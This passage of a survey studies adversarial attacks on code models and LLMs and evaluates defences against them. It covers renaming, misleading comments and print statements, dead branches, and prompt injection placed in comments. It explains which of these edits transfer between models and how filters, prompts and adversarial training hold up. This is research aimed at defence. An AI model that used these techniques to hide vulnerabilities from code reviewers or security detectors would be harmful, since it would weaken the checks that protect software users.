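That study compares Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same tasks and five runs of each. The tasks are ordinary code generation and bug fixing, so the comparison doesn't measure robustness, but the same design would work for altered code. Comparing different models is less reliable. In tests by Gao and colleagues, false comments harmed GPT-4o, which couldn't reason before answering, far more than GPT-5, which could. But Qwen3-235B, which could also reason, lost even more accuracy than GPT-4o.

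LLMs can also follow instructions. A user can tell an LLM to ignore dead code or comments, but an attacker can put instructions into a comment, as Sun and colleagues did in their prompt injection test. A seq2seq model would process such a comment only as more words.

### Why should an attack transfer at all?

Research on image classifiers offers two main explanations for why attacks transfer between models. The first is that models trained on similar data learn the same useful but fragile features. In code, the word `sort` in a variable name is such a feature, because it often indicates a sorting function but an attacker can add it anywhere. The second is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between their answers, so an input pushed across one model's boundary is likely to cross another's.

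Both explanations predict more transfer between similar models. A simple calculation makes this more precise. Suppose an attacker chooses from a fixed set of edits, each of which does some damage to the source model and some to the target. Let m be the average damage a random edit does to the target, and d the damage done by the best edit for the target. Let ρ be the correlation between the damage to the two models, where 1 means that the same edits work equally well on both and 0 means no relation. If the damage follows a bell curve on both models, the best edit for the source does, on average, this much damage to the target:

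transferred damage = m + ρ · (d − m)

A random control measures the first term, m. The source model adds the second term, so only that term supports claim (a), that the same altered program fools both models. Claim (b), that the same method works when the attacker reruns it on the target, depends on d being well above m.

We can roughly estimate ρ from the results of Zhou and colleagues. Random names lowered their small transformer's BLEU score by 17.2 points. Programs altered to fool the transformer itself lowered it by 31.4, and programs altered to fool the LSTM lowered it by 25.5, which gives a ρ of about 0.6 for the LSTM. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the graph network and 0.2 for Rencos. This order fits the theory, since the LSTM and the transformer both process code as a sequence, while the graph network uses its structure and Rencos also looks up similar code. The exact values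 are uncertain because of differences between the random and chosen edits in that experiment.

Similar models don't always have a high ρ. Renaming attacks computed on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B hid 27% of flaws from the 32B model. Attacking the 32B model directly hid 93%, and random names hid somewhere between 7% and 30%. Treating these success rates as damage gives a ρ of at most about 0.23, even though the two models have the same developer and vocabulary. The search may have found a name that worked only because of a quirk of the 14B model. Optimised comments transferred much better between the same two models, so ρ depends on the type of edit as well as on the models. Li and Tang also ranked the most sensitive places in a program for different models and found correlations below 0.1 between the rankings.

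The theory predicts that some attacks on seq2seq will transfer to GPT-4 through shared features, because both models have learned from public code what certain words usually mean. Edits that exploit seq2seq's limited vocabulary or small training set should have little effect on GPT-4. Meaningful words should transfer better than strange strings, which fits the success of the readable names that Wang and colleagues computed on CodeT5+.

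Similar boundaries are a less likely explanation here, because seq2seq and the LLMs didn't choose from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues drew the wrong names on each LLM's list at random from about 14,000, so seq2seq's wrong name would have been on the list only about 4% of the time, and the LLMs could rarely have made the same mistake. Adding seq2seq's wrong name to every list would be a simple test for shared features. If the LLMs chose it more often after the edits than after random edits, the edits would be pushing both kinds of model towards the same meaning.

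## Do defences remove the weakness?

If attacks transfer because different models rely on the same fragile features, a defender can train the model to rely on them less, or remove them from the code before the model reads it. Researchers have tried both, first on the small networks and later on LLMs. A low attack success rate (ASR) isn't enough to show that a defence works, because the defence may lower accuracy on unaltered code, and an attacker who knows about it may find edits that get past it.

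### Training small models on attacked programs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The goal is to find the weights θ that

minimise the average over programs of [ max L(θ, P′, y) over all allowed P′ ]

Here P′ is any version of the program that the attacker can produce within the budget, y is the correct name, and L is the model's error. The attack searches for the maximum inside the brackets, and ordinary training performs the minimisation outside them. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so training approximates it with a few steps of an attack. The model therefore learns to resist only the edits that this attack can find.

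Srikant and colleagues retrained seq2seq in this way, using either the older attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues or their own best one. They then attacked each model at one site per program:

| Training | Older attack | Alternating optimisation | Alternating optimisation, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| With the older attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| With the smoothed attack | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

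Training with the smoothed attack cut that attack's success rate by more than half. It also made the three attacks almost equally effective, so attackers no longer gained much from a better search. But some weak points remained, and the test allowed edits at only one site, the setting in which attacks are weakest. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on unaltered code, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced it.

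### Hiding suspicious names

Yefet and colleagues did measure this loss of performance when they tested defences for code2vec. They used methods whose names the undefended model predicted correctly, so its F1 on them was 100. The attacks in the table are non-targeted.

| Defence | F1 on unaltered code | ASR, renaming | ASR, dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94% | 78% |
| Hide the most unusual name | 97.9 | 26% | 3% |
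| Hide all variable names | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all variable names, in training too | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31% | 1% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on attacked programs | 85.1 | 86% | 69% |

The filter for unusual names compares each variable's vector with the average vector of the other names and values in the method. It replaces the most distant variable with an "unknown" marker if the distance exceeds a set threshold. The filter requires no retraining and lowers F1 by about 2%. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also hide more useful names.

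The filter's benefit depended on which method name the attacker wanted code2vec to predict. Without the filter, targeted renaming towards `mergeFrom` succeeded 90% of the time, but with the filter it almost never worked. For `load`, the success rate fell only from 44% to 40%, perhaps because names that suggest loading look normal in many methods. Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see code2vec but not the filter. An attacker who knew the filter's threshold could search only among names that stay below it, so the protection is probably weaker than measured.

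Hiding every variable name makes these two attacks impossible, but it also lowers code2vec's F1. The drop was 20 points when the model had been trained with names, but only about 10 when it had been trained without them. Roughly half of its dependence on names was therefore avoidable, because the model could learn to use other evidence in the code instead. Hiding names doesn't protect against other kinds of edit, as the attacks on seq2seq with masked names showed.

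### Telling an LLM to undo the edits

Users of a commercial LLM can't retrain it freely, so Zhang and colleagues defended the five LLMs they studied by changing the prompt. They assumed the defender knows which kinds of edits the attacker makes and has some altered programs along with the correct name for each.

Two of the prompts were used earlier as a rough measure of noise: the added examples, and the hand-written instruction to remove print statements and false branches. GPT-4 wrote the instructions for the other two after seeing a few programs before and after the attack, one with a description of the edits and one without. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4's instructions only on the two OpenAI models. The table shows the ASR of the programs computed on seq2seq.

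| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-Instant-1 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.49% | 21.04% | 25.11% | 22.99% |
| Altered examples added | 30.15% | 14.63% | 9.70% | 10.91% |
| Hand-written instruction | 24.71% | 16.57% | 19.20% | 20.97% |
| GPT-4's instruction, from examples alone | 10.48% | 4.30% | – | – |
| GPT-4's instruction, with the edits described | 6.07% | 3.86% | – | – |

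In two places, the paper's text describes the defences more favourably than its tables support. It reports that the instruction from examples alone removed the attack's effect entirely, but the tables show that some errors remained. It also reports that added examples helped CodeLlama, but the model's ASR rose from 53.33% to 66.67%.

The last row is still a very good result. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got 5.0% of the unaltered functions wrong, slightly more than the 3.9% it got wrong after the edits. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 5.7% and 6.1%. The edits no longer did any measurable harm, and the remaining errors look like ordinary instability. Evidently, both models could already disregard the edits but didn't fully do so with the original prompt.

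How the LLMs did so is less clear, because they never wrote out the cleaned code. They may have worked out the original program or given less weight to print statements and odd branches. In an earlier two-step version, the LLM first wrote out the cleaned program and then named it. Sometimes it recovered the original code exactly and still chose the wrong name.

The instructions GPT-4 wrote may have worked better than Zhang and colleagues' own because they also asked for valid code that keeps the original logic. Listing more kinds of edit doesn't seem to be the main reason. A hand-written prompt that also asked the LLM to rename variables did worse than the one in the table. The instruction GPT-4 wrote from examples alone, which just asks for the removal of unnecessary elements, was nearly as effective on GPT-4 as the more detailed one.

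In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues tried the same defences against misleading print statements written by an LLM:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, one statement | GPT-3.5, five | GPT-4, one statement | GPT-4, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.69% | 50.91% | 18.66% | 21.94% |
| Altered examples added | 31.14% | 43.33% | 14.93% | 8.81% |
| Hand-written instruction | 36.90% | 41.68% | 11.79% | 12.69% |
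| GPT-4's instruction, from examples alone | 27.35% | 38.88% | 12.84% | 17.91% |
| GPT-4's instruction, with the edits described | 33.94% | 40.69% | 12.99% | 22.24% |

The instruction that had almost eliminated the seq2seq attack on GPT-4 did nothing against five of these statements, even though it mentions print statements. The wording may matter, because GPT-4's instruction asks for the removal of "added" print statements. The model therefore has to judge which ones don't belong, and may leave in one whose message reads naturally. The hand-written instruction doesn't require this judgement, and it cut the ASR to 12.69%. No prompt reduced GPT-3.5's ASR on five statements below 38%.

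The option to answer "I don't know" is a poor defence compared with GPT-4's best instruction. GPT-3.5 named about 10% of the altered functions correctly with the option, and about 94% with the instruction. The option lowered GPT-3.5's ASR to 6.43%, close to the result with the instruction, but only because the ASR doesn't count "I don't know" as an error.

Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, had earlier trained small models to abstain on unfamiliar code. They added unlabelled code from outside the task and trained the models to score it differently from familiar code, so that a threshold on the score could determine when to abstain. They report that this also made the models more resistant to altered programs.

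### Using an LLM to clean up names

An LLM can also protect a smaller model. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how natural the names were in programs from four renaming attacks. Programs from ALERT, which was designed to choose natural names, averaged only 1.94, and those from MHM averaged 1.16. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on GPT-4's ratings and corrections to build EP-Shield, which flags programs with unnatural names and replaces those names with more suitable ones.

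When an attack had fooled CodeBERT, EP-Shield's clean-up restored the right answer in 98.8% of cases in clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing), 95.9% in vulnerability detection and 91.1% in code summarisation (describing the code in words). Fine-tuning CodeBERT on attacked programs restored 89.3%, 92.2% and 74.7% respectively. EP-Shield also restored 87% to 99.5% of the answers, depending on the model, after an attack that it hadn't seen in training.

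The clean-up worked less well for authorship attribution, restoring 69% to 77% of the answers. This is probably because it can erase an author's choice of names, which is part of the evidence for who wrote a program.

With a threshold of 2, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of unaltered programs. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch more attacks but increase the false alarms to between 7% and 17%. The lower threshold misses many attacks. In code summarisation, GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or more to about 43% of the programs that Beam-Attack had used to fool CodeBERT. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for names that get high scores. Mu and colleagues didn't test an attack adapted to EP-Shield.

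Even before fine-tuning, the Qwen model restored 64% to 81% of CodeBERT's answers in clone detection, so an LLM can often infer better names from the rest of the code. But any new name might have restored some of these answers, since the attacks used names chosen specifically to fool CodeBERT. Replacing the suspicious names with random ones would show how much the LLM's understanding of the code contributed.

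### Defending LLM vulnerability detectors

Sun and colleagues tested three defences for LLMs that detect vulnerabilities. The simplest deletes comments and preprocessor lines, which in C include macro definitions and the markers around blocks that the compiler skips. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for the three kinds of edit that use comments or preprocessor lines, because the attacker's text never reached the detector. It had no effect on attacks that use renaming or dead branches.

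Sun and colleagues warn that this deletion also changes the detector's answers on unaltered code:

| Detector | Vulnerable functions found, before → after | Safe functions flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1,121 → 1,179 | 11.0% → 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1,552 → 1,685 | 16.8% → 18.0% |
| CodeAstra | 3,454 → 3,457 | 70.0% → 63.4% |

These changes are mostly improvements, as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeAstra found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms, though the paper fairly treats them as a sign of instability. Deleting macros could still cause trouble in other programs, for example if a deleted macro defines the size of a buffer.

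The second defence makes five copies of a function, renames up to two randomly chosen identifiers in each, and takes a majority vote of the detector's answers. It reduced the ASR of optimised names from 43.49% to 34.57% for Llama 3.1-8B, from 85.41% to 82.71% for CodeAstra, and from 16.27% to 14.63% for StarCoder2-15B. Sun and colleagues conclude that the optimised names withstand small random changes.

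A simpler explanation is that most copies still contained the attacker's name. In a function with ten identifiers, renaming two of them removes that name from a given copy with a probability of 20%. The probability of removing it from at least three of the five copies is

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%

So even if every copy without the attacker's name gave the right answer, the vote would rarely change. Renaming all local variables in each copy would be a better test.

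The third defence is adversarial fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on vulnerable functions with and without the five kinds of edit, along with 500 safe functions. They then computed new adversarial text using the fine-tuned model, so the attacker could adapt to the defence.

| Edit | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
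| Skipped block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Unused macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| At least one of the five | 99.87% | 96.12% |

The fine-tuning almost completely stopped two of the edits from working but made renaming twice as effective. A lucky search is unlikely to explain the increase, since renaming attacks on the original model averaged 31% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The fine-tuned model also found fewer of the vulnerable functions in unaltered code, 24.7% compared with 31.0% before.

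The model may have reached near-zero rates on comments and skipped blocks through a shortcut, without learning to ignore them. Every altered function in the training data was vulnerable, and the edits contained fixed wording around the optimised text, so the model could have learned that this wording means "vulnerable". That would explain why fine-tuning didn't help against renaming, which has no such wording. However, dead branches do have it and still worked 68% of the time. Adding the edits to safe functions would settle the question, because a model that had learned the shortcut would start to call those functions vulnerable.

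Fine-tuning on attacked programs was unreliable in other studies too. It barely protected code2vec from renaming, and when Mu and colleagues tried it on CodeGPT, another small model, it restored only 21% of the answers in clone detection.

### Why known edits are easier to stop

The prompts by Zhang and colleagues nearly eliminated one attack, while adversarial fine-tuning left Llama 3.1-8B open to another. Part of the reason is that the two tests measure different things. Let D be the defended model and L its error. Zhang and colleagues measured

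L(D(P′)), for programs P′ chosen to fool seq2seq

whereas an attacker who can adapt looks for

max L(D(P′)), over all P′ the attacker can produce

An LLM's maximum error over all the programs an attacker could produce is at least as high as its error on any fixed set of them. The LLM can succeed on a fixed set by recognising a few familiar edits, which is fairly easy once the prompt describes them. To resist an adaptive attacker, it has to handle every edit that remains possible, because the attacker needs only one that works.

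Recent work on detectors suggests that changing the code a model receives helps more than adding instructions to its prompt. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that against an adaptive attacker, prompt instructions helped little and sometimes backfired, separately analysing the code without comments helped more, and filtering out unverifiable comments beforehand worked best. According to the related-work section of *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), prompt defences and adversarial training provide only some resilience to transferred attacks.

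Renaming is harder to block than comments because a defender can't delete all names. But replacing the local variables with `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance, would turn every renamed version of a program into the same text, so renaming local variables could no longer change the detector's answer. This would make code2vec much less accurate, but might reduce accuracy far less for an LLM that can follow a program without meaningful names, as GPT-5 did when predicting outputs. Sun and colleagues didn't test this defence. The defence would also leave dead branches in place. A simple tool can delete a branch with the condition `if (0)`, but no tool can recognise all code that never runs.
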